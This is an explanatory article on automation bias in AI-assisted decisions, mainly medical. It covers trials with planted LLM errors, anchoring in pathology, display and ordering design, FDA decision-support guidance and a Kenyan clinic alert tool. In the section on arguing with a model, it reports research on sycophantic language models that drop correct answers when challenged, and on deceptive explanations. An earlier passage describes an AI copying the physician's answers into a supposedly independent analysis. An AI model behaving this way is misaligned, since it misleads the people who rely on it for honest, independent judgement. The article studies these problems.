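Screening software marks a spot on an image, and the person reading the image has to interpret it. A *large language model* (LLM) is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. It can propose a diagnosis for a whole case and give reasons for it, which can sound just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, measured the harm that wrong advice from a large language model (LLM) can do. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to check their output. They could use their normal reference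 sources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model.

Half of the physicians, chosen at random, were offered ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases came in random order to keep the physicians from spotting a pattern.

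Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with an error range of roughly 8 to 20. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18 points.

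These averages understate the loss in the flawed cases, because three of the six cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss in the other three was twice the average, or about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. Those figures may be too high, because a physician who noticed one planted error may have started to doubt the sound advice too and done worse on those cases. The averages also include physicians whom the advice couldn't have misled, since only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

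The 18-point gap is the more reliable of the two results, because the scoring of the main outcome changed. In the April 2025 plan for *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), the top diagnosis earned two of about 23 points, and the rest were for alternative diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and next steps. In the record of the completed trial, the top diagnosis earns 18 of about 30 points, so the main score became largely a measure of whether the physician had named the right disease. The separate score for the top diagnosis gives full, half or no credit under both schemes.

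### Wrong advice compared with right advice

Both groups had the same training and access to the same tool, so the difference between their scores comes from the content of the advice. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group that received none. A physician who ignored a flawed recommendation would still tend to score below a colleague who was given the correct answer. Some of the 14-point difference therefore reflects help that the group with flawed advice didn't get, rather than harm from being misled, so attributing all of it to automation bias overstates the bias.

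This matters for whether doctors should have the tool at all. Suppose that right advice adds *g* points to a physician's score, compared with no advice, and that wrong advice takes away *l*. If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the average benefit of access is

(1 − *e*)*g* − *el*,

which is positive as long as *e* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). The trial estimates the sum *g* + *l*, at about 28 points by the calculation above, but not how the sum divides. If right advice adds 21 points and wrong advice costs 7, the tool is worth having until it is wrong in 75% of cases. If the figures are the other way round, the limit is 25%.

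The trial can't measure the real error rate either, because the researchers chose to make half of the recommendations wrong. The planted errors may also differ from an LLM's own mistakes, which probably cluster in difficult cases, where the physician is more likely to be wrong too and so less able to notice them.

An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a better idea of whether access to an LLM helps. In it, 58 physicians in Pakistan, again all trained, used either an LLM and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The researchers did not tamper with the LLM, so any errors were ones it made on its own. Physicians with the LLM scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, and both groups took about as long per case. For these physicians and cases, the LLM's help far outweighed any harm from its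 mistakes. The LLM alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

### A traffic light on each recommendation

The Lahore team then tested a possible protection in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 72 trained physicians saw six recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also got two kinds of reminder: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, displayed above the recommendation, and a rating of that particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

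According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences registration of this follow-up, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each stated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was higher than that but short of 100%.
- Green meant that all three were completely confident. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even then.

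Physicians with the reminders scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the planted errors lowered scores as much as in the first trial, the reminders recovered about half of the loss, but the share could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly all of it.

The result combines all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from physicians trusting sound advice more readily rather than catching errors. Every physician in the group got both reminders, so the trial can't show which of them worked. The light seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure is the same for every case and doesn't indicate which recommendation to doubt.

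The planted errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be in a clinic. GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations issued under its own name, and it could flag the errors researchers had inserted into some of them when the text contradicted its own conclusions. It is much less likely to flag a mistake that ChatGPT makes itself, and the other two models may well make the same mistake, which is again the problem of correlated errors. A light that stays orange or turns green on a wrong diagnosis could do harm, just as mammogram readers missed more cancers when the AI had left the image unmarked.

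### Being overruled and being pulled

Physicians who follow wrong advice may have abandoned a correct judgement, never formed one, or shifted only part of the way towards the AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* measured abandoned correct judgements and partial shifts separately. 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. These came from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

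The study counted automation bias only when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test. Automation bias occurred in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate must be higher among assessments where the expert was right alone and the AI was wrong, since the bias could occur only in those.

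Correct AI advice led experts to change a wrong answer to a right one only 29 times. At the 25% cutoff, more judgements therefore changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Some of these reversals probably weren't caused by the AI, since a person who estimates the same image twice will sometimes cross the cutoff. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

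*Anchoring* is the pull that a figure exerts on a person's own estimate, whether or not the final decision changes. The usual model treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate.

A weight *w* of 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it. The experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own 0.55. The study fitted the two weights separately, so they don't quite add up to 1. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end up at about 29%. This crosses the line, even though the expert never decided to trust the AI.

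| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the expert's own | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Time pressure from the countdown did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made them worse. Counting changed decisions would miss most of this effect, which may be why earlier studies disagree about it.

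Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible, so a weight near one half is not in itself a mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's figure when it was worse than their own, though less far. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, over 15). This would protect them from bad advice but also reduce the benefit they get from good advice.

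### Errors that people can't see, and errors they let stand

A physician who rejects a diagnosis usually has to find a better one. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, this kind of extra work made the online workers reject fewer figures. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct it, so that rejecting an output creates no extra work for the person judging it. That could work for spreadsheets or insurance claims, but it seems hard to arrange in a consulting room.

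Whether the workers caught an error depended far more on its type. They noticed 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. Getting wrong figures early on did not make them more careful. Some workers started with three wrong figures and others with three right ones, and both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. However, the workers who started with wrong figures would have had to notice the errors to learn from them.

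An LLM's subtle diagnostic errors belong with the 31%. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does little to help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise one.

But knowledge isn't always enough to catch an error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek schoolteachers needed almost no knowledge to spot a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list that labelled each of the five answers correct or incorrect, and a mark of 5 out of 10, which they could change. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, the 5 was too generous. Teachers were randomly told that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

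When the mark was too harsh, teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if they believed the harsh mark came from an AI. The 22% is relative, and a teacher who left the mark at 5 was at most 3 points from the fair one. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference. Teachers credited the harsh AI with more ability and responsibility, which statistically accounted for over half of the effect.

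By contrast, the radiologists in Strasbourg corrected an AI's mistakes more readily than a colleague's. The teachers seem to have trusted the AI more when its error looked like something a competent examiner would do, as being strict apparently did.

### Does training help?

The strongest evidence for training comes from comparing the earlier Lahore trial with an American one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians similar cases, with or without an LLM, but no comparable training course. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the LLM scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

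The untrained Americans achieved about an eighth of the improvement that the LLM could have given them (2 of 16 points). The trained physicians in Pakistan achieved about 70% (an adjusted 27.5 of a possible 39 points). According to LUMS, these physicians outscored the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says those cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed.

Training is only one possible reason for this large difference. The American physicians did much better unaided (74% against 43%), the LLMs were different versions, and the public had had another year to become familiar with chatbots. The Lahore paper concludes that there is a "critical need for AI education", but its trial did not test the course, because both groups took it and differed only in their access to the LLM.

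The trials also tested different skills. In the two trials where physicians used the LLM themselves, a course on prompting could help them get better answers. In the trial with planted errors, the recommendations were already written, so only the instruction on checking them could help. Physicians who had taken the course still lost 14 points. They might have lost more without it, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial shows only that 20 hours of instruction do not make wrong advice harmless.

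Other evidence suggests that familiarity and professional standing are poor substitutes for practice in spotting errors. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark were those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or called themselves confident with technology. In experiments described by Digital Health Insights, physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted by how well they would respond to a drug. The physicians saw how each patient fared but did not notice the AI's mistake, even in a version where the drug had no effect. They apparently did no better than laypeople in an earlier study.

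Teaching doctors to be more suspicious of AI could also backfire. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with them than without. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-ray. Training that lowered their trust in all AI predictions would lead them to give the predictions even less weight, and it wouldn't correct the mistake about independence.

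A proper test of training would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. Training that works as a safeguard should reduce the loss from flawed advice without reducing the benefit of sound advice. None of these studies ran such a test. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the teacher experiment, argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The team is now developing a course for teachers based on this idea.

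## What the reviewer is shown, and in what order

Changing what a system displays is cheaper than retraining the people who use it. The software can show its recommendation before or after the reviewer has formed an opinion. It can also show reasons, a confidence figure or a list of the data it used. Some of this added information makes reviewers more likely to follow wrong advice.

### A trial of who goes first

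In the winter of 2024–25, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with an AI that gave its analysis either before or after they gave theirs (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). The AI was GPT-4 with a long custom prompt. The physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

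- In the AI-first group (27 physicians), they pasted the case into the system and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before answering.
- In the physician-first group (43 physicians), they answered with ordinary sources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, then pasted in both the case and their answers. After reading the AI's analysis they could keep or revise what they had written.

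The system could then compare the two opinions in a table. Each row listed a diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and a short critique with the evidence on each side. The physician-first group saw this table automatically, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. Both groups could then ask the system questions.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 75% |
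| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did clearly better with AI, in either order, than with ordinary sources. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. The physician-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI, and some of its improvement after that may have come from looking at the case twice, since the trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

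The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 16 points. These are the decisions that would affect a patient, but they carry only four of the 19 marks, so the lead is about a third of a mark. The uncertainty range may be too narrow, because the calculation seems to treat every case as independent although each physician supplied three or four.

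The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues gained far more than those in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, who used an ordinary chatbot on the same cases. Everett and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the customised design, but their physicians were also more used to AI (about 9% had never tried it, against 32% in the earlier trial), and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show how much the table and critiques contributed.

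### The cases that got worse

Because the physician-first group answered twice, the researchers could see what the AI changed. Marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 (8%) and stayed the same in 83. The gains were also much bigger than the losses. Eight cases went from no marks to full marks, whereas 11 of the 12 that got worse lost just one mark. In total, the physicians gained 102 marks and lost 13.

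Some one-mark losses may reflect inconsistent marking rather than bad advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the 8% includes all the cases in which the AI was right and could do little harm, so the figure does not measure how often physicians follow wrong recommendations.

There is no such figure for the AI-first group, because nobody knows what those physicians would have answered alone. The AI may have led some of them to abandon a good diagnosis, but the data would not show it.

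### An AI that copies the physician

The physician-first order was supposed to produce two independent opinions. The prompt told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but the physician had pasted in the case and the answers together, and a language model generates its reply from all the text it receives.

After noticing signs of copying in the transcripts, the researchers checked 29 cases from each group. In 48% of the physician-first cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. To see how often this would happen anyway, they compared the AI's lists from the AI-first group with the answers physicians in the other group had given to the same cases, and found complete overlap in only 3%. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of the physician-first cases and 24% of the comparisons.

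This was an unplanned check on two of the six cases, with another GPT model judging which phrases matched. Still, 14 cases out of 29 against one is too large a difference to be due to chance. The comparison table makes the copying worse, because it would list a copied diagnosis as proposed by "both", and the physician would reasonably take that as confirmation. Without the table, the copying might have been harmless, since the AI listed five diagnoses and could include the physician's three while ranking a better one first.

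Instructing the model to ignore the physician's answers evidently isn't enough. It would be safer to withhold them until the model has completed its own analysis, which is a small change to the software.

The copying suggests another explanation for the AI-first group's lead. Those physicians may have done better because they got better advice, not because they were more willing to take it. They also had access to the AI throughout, and more of them questioned it (89% against 67%).

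### Should reviewers record their own judgement first?

Common advice for reducing automation bias is to have reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice, and found that these measures reduced over-reliance compared with only explaining the recommendation. Everett and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI results anchored radiologists who saw them before making their own assessment.

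Recording a reviewer's judgement before showing them the AI's keeps the second opinion independent, and therefore useful. It also makes disagreements visible. Committing to an answer first did not stop the physicians from revising it. Fourteen of the 43 never questioned the AI after reading its analysis, and all 14 changed something.

The main drawback is the extra time. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, physician-first cases took 92 seconds longer, on top of about ten and a half minutes. With those six included, the difference was 57 seconds and could be due to chance. A reviewer could probably keep most of the benefit by writing down a provisional diagnosis instead of completing the whole form. In double-read breast screening, the safeguard adds almost no time because readers already record an opinion.

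The possible loss of accuracy is a more serious objection, but this trial can't settle it, because the AI was better than the physicians. Take the cases where a reviewer working alone would have disagreed with the AI. Suppose that the AI is right in a share *q* of them, and that the reviewer ends up following it in a share *f*, with no ability to tell good advice from bad. The share settled correctly is

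*qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*).

If showing the AI's answer first raises *f* from 60% to 80%, and the AI is right in 75% of these cases, the share settled correctly rises from 55% to 65%. If the AI is right in only 40% of them, that share falls from 48% to 44%. More deference helps whenever *q* is above one half, even if the reviewers exercise no judgement.

The AI outscored unaided physicians by 12 points, so an order that made physicians defer to it more often would look better. The same order could do harm with a weaker AI, or with a strong one on the kinds of patients it handles badly. To settle the question, a trial would need to put deliberate errors in some of the recommendations, hide the physicians' answers from the AI, and show both groups the same table.

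From the evidence, I think it is worth a minute or so for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, where mistakes are serious and someone will look at the disagreements.

### Testing what goes on the screen

Order matters less if the display itself helps reviewers tell good recommendations from bad. Any item on the screen can affect two rates, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch and the share of right ones that they keep. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and an item changes the first rate by *C* points and the second by *K*, overall accuracy on yes-or-no decisions changes by

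*eC* + (1 − *e*)*K*.

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a display that leads reviewers to keep 2 percentage points more of its right advice but catch 18 points less of its wrong advice leaves overall accuracy unchanged. So a display can raise overall accuracy while making reviewers much worse at catching errors, which is usually the reason for having reviewers. A useful test has to report both rates and include enough wrong recommendations to measure how often reviewers catch them.

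| Shown to the reviewer | Test | Sign that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | Compare it with no AI at all | It corrects more decisions than it spoils |
| Confidence figure | Show the same recommendations with and without it | Extra overrides fall mainly on wrong recommendations |
| Error rates | Compare one overall rate with a rate for this type of case | Reviewers grow warier only where the system is weak |
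| Explanation | Attach equally fluent reasons to right and wrong recommendations | Reviewers catch more errors, and don't just agree more |
| Evidence used | Plant a wrong input, such as another patient's test result, in some cases | Reviewers spot it and leave sound cases alone |
| What the system did not see | Put a fact outside its data, decisive in some cases and irrelevant in others | Overrides rise only where the fact is decisive |

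The most direct comparison of AI recommendations with and without explanations comes from outside medicine. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 proposals with no AI, with a recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and written reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the reviewers were 72 experts and 156 non-expert volunteers, the proposals were entries to a 2024 health competition, and the AI advice came from GPT-4.

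iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that recommendations improved people's decisions when given without reasons but not when given with them, even though people followed the recommendations with reasons more often. The harm seems to have come mainly from advice to reject. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the experiment, reports that written reasons made people more willing to reject proposals, so they let fewer weak ones through but turned down more good ones.

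Okoone also reports that people in both AI groups agreed with the AI about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those who never saw its advice. Measuring only agreement would therefore have missed the difference between the two displays. "Good" here means that four experts wanted to advance the proposal, which is a weaker standard than a confirmed diagnosis.

Medical studies suggest something similar. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) found that image-based explanations did not protect clinicians from being misled by a deliberately biased AI. In a newer experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions, some with only a prediction and others with added explanations, including text from an LLM. Digital Health Insights reports that the explanations did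 more harm than good in some situations.

Explanations can still help when they reveal something reviewers can act on. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers, deciding on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's default predictions. Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it had marked down women or non-White borrowers. By the usual four-way count, these overrides were errors because the AI's recommendation was more profitable.

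The same participants avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment, although they still wanted the predictions. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, so they seem to have preferred not to know about the discrimination. If reviewers must ask for an explanation, they may not read it in the cases where it matters. In a secondary experiment, participants also undervalued explanations that complemented their private information and would have improved their accuracy.

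**Confidence figures.** A system's confidence figures are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that it is right in 80% of the cases it marks 80%. Suppose again that the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer in 800. The AI is 97.5% confident in 800 cases and 60% confident in the other 200, and both figures are calibrated. A reviewer who follows the AI in the 800 and decides alone in the 200 gets 780 of the first group and 160 of the second right, for a total of 940.

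That gain depends on the reviewer still being right in 80% of the 200 doubtful cases. If those cases are hard for everyone and the reviewer's accuracy also falls to 60%, the gain disappears. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found something similar in 2020. Confidence scores helped people trust an AI at the right times but did not by themselves improve decisions.

The traffic light in the second Lahore trial is the closest recent test with physicians, but it was shown together with an accuracy figure. Clinics in Kenya have tried a graded warning instead. Calibration matters because people's own confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, about 96% of physicians agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Those physicians must include some whose answers got worse.

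**Error rates.** A single overall error rate doesn't show the reviewer which recommendations to doubt. It can only change how much they trust the system overall, which tends to raise one of the two rates and lower the other. That could still help people who start with the wrong level of trust, such as the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Error rates for particular kinds of case should be more useful. A reader who knows that a system misses more cancers in dense breasts can examine those images more closely and read the rest as usual.

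In theory, it is most useful to show reviewers which information the AI used and which it lacked, because this helps them recognise when they know something the AI doesn't. Adam Hart's supervisor would have understood why Hart's objection deserved attention if the screen had noted that the sepsis alert had no access to dialysis records.

But a gap in the AI's data doesn't make its recommendation wrong, as the London panels' reliance on earlier mammograms showed. A good display would therefore show which fact is missing and roughly how much it usually matters.

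### Arguing with a model

A reviewer who doubts an LLM's recommendation can challenge it and get a reply, which can work well. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI wrote that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the case did not mention one, which anyone could check. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and the model withdrew the claim.

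In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that the chatbots of the time often abandoned even correct answers when a user questioned them. Everett and colleagues link such behaviour to training in which models learn to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. People tend to rate agreement favourably, so the model learns to agree. Newer models may do this less, but a hospital can't assume so without testing the product it uses.

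How much a concession is worth depends on how selectively the model concedes. In the original thousand cases, the reviewer was right in 80 of the 260 disagreements, or 31%. Suppose that the model gives way to 90% of correct objections:

- If it also gives way to 60% of mistaken ones, a reviewer who wins the argument is right only 40% of the time.
- If it gives way to just 10% of mistaken ones, the figure is 80%.
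- If it gives way to 90% of both, the figure stays at 31%, and the argument has revealed nothing.

A buyer could measure these rates with a script of correct and mistaken objections to recommendations whose accuracy is already known.

The opposite danger is that a model gives convincing reasons for a wrong answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This may be partly because honest explanations often support what people already think, leaving less to change. The experiment did not test medical decisions, but it is a reason not to judge a model's explanations by how convincing they are.

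The system in the trial by Everett and colleagues could give different recommendations for the same case, so a reviewer who disliked an answer could repeat the question until they got one they liked. Asking again is therefore no substitute for a second opinion. It seems sensible to save both the model's first recommendation and the reviewer's first judgement. Otherwise a disagreement that ended in a concession would look like agreement in the records, and nobody would think to send it to arbitration.

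### The FDA's test of independent review

Under American law, the answers to some of these questions determine whether software counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted clinical decision support software that meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its current interpretation of these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29.

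In outline, to avoid being classed as a device, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it. Under the fourth criterion, it must let the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Breast-screening AI analyses images, so it remains a device however well its recommendations are explained.

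For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- what the software is for, and which users and patients it is meant for;
- which data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- how the developers built and validated it, including results for groups in which it performs unevenly or is untested;
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

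The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. FDA also advises them to put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the user.

One of its examples is a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and described its purpose and overall performance, but it fails because the clinician can't tell which information it used, whether the validation data resemble their own patients, or which factors drove the recommendation. A program that suggests treatments for kidney failure passes because it matches the patient's details to named guidelines and flags any missing data.

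This standard requires more from an explanation than GPT-4's fluent paragraph gave the competition screeners. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said at a town hall in March that software built on an LLM may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. A paragraph of reasons would probably not be enough, since a clinician could find it persuasive and still have no way to check the data or the validation behind it.

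FDA also holds that reviewers need time to review a recommendation independently. It treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as failing the fourth criterion. It reasons that automation bias increases under time pressure, although the research on that is mixed.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance does not define "time-critical". At the town hall, the official said that a prediction of heart trouble within 24 hours fails, but that not every prediction of harm in that time would.

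The larger weakness is that a developer can meet the criterion by disclosing information, without showing that this helps clinicians catch more errors. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to test usability. When someone at the town hall asked what kind of testing would be enough, the official said that FDA had no specific recommendations but might ask for such evidence if it doubted that a product qualified.

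FDA may ask for more from generative AI that does count as a device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Its proposed tests would cover calibration, false confidence and automation bias, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA paper also lists five ways to confirm how a device performs in clinical settings. Two of them, running the device on past cases and running it silently alongside normal care, can't reveal automation bias because no clinician acts on its recommendations.

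## Colour-coded warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has run the same LLM tool for two groups of clinicians but shown its output to only one, so the effect of its advice can be measured. The tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during the visit and responds with a green, yellow or red signal.

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The AI tool then showed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

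### How AI Consult works

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that after eight months clinicians were doing so in 47% of visits. Some clinicians used it only for difficult cases, so it couldn't help when they were confident but wrong. The second version, introduced in January 2025, therefore checks every visit automatically.

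Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the process. The electronic record has fields for the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of these and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what deserves each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

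- **Green** means no concern and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician makes the final decision and can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. After any change, the model checks the notes again and may return a different colour. In one example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis, but the patient's blood test showed anaemia. The tool flagged this, and the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

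Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. It first considered running it only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

### What a green tick can hide

The clinician writes something down before seeing any advice, as in the physician-first group of the trial by Everett and colleagues. But the AI reads what the clinician wrote, so its advice is not independent. It also can't take into account a symptom the clinician never recorded.

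A disagreement becomes visible only when the AI raises a yellow or red alert. If the clinician makes a mistake and the AI misses it, the screen shows a green tick and the clinician has nothing to override. Korom and colleagues had physicians rate the records of a sample of visits, and the ratings show how often this happened. The table gives the share of visits with an error in each part of the care, grouped by the last colour the AI gave that part. It includes visits in which the AI ran silently.

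| Errors in | Ended red | Ended yellow | Ended green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were informative about three of the four parts, but not about tests. Even so, physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the final treatment colour was green. Some of these errors are probably differences of opinion, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only modestly more often than chance.

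Penda added the green tick because clinicians who saw no signal kept waiting in case a warning was coming. Njeri told NPR that she values hearing that she is on the right track. But if clinicians treat a tick as clearance, they could become less careful and miss errors, as Taib's readers missed more cancers on unmarked mammograms. To test this, a researcher would have to give two groups of clinicians the same flawed notes, one with a false green tick and the other with no signal.

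### The 2025 study

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, from the end of January to mid-April 2025. For the other half it ran silently. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The published total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. (OpenAI's web page gives one group as 20,859 instead of 20,589, which accounts for the difference.)

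A panel of 108 physicians rated a random 5,666 of the visits without knowing which group they came from. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians who saw the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions; the absolute rates, calculated from the paper's other figures, fell from about 35% to 29% of visits for diagnostic errors and from about 57% to 49% for treatment errors.

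UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, suggests that these unusually high starting rates and the non-standard way of counting errors may have inflated the benefit. The physicians also judged only the written record. The tool prompted clinicians to write more (about 600 characters per note by the end, against 490 in the silent group), so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the alert group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the silent group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered.

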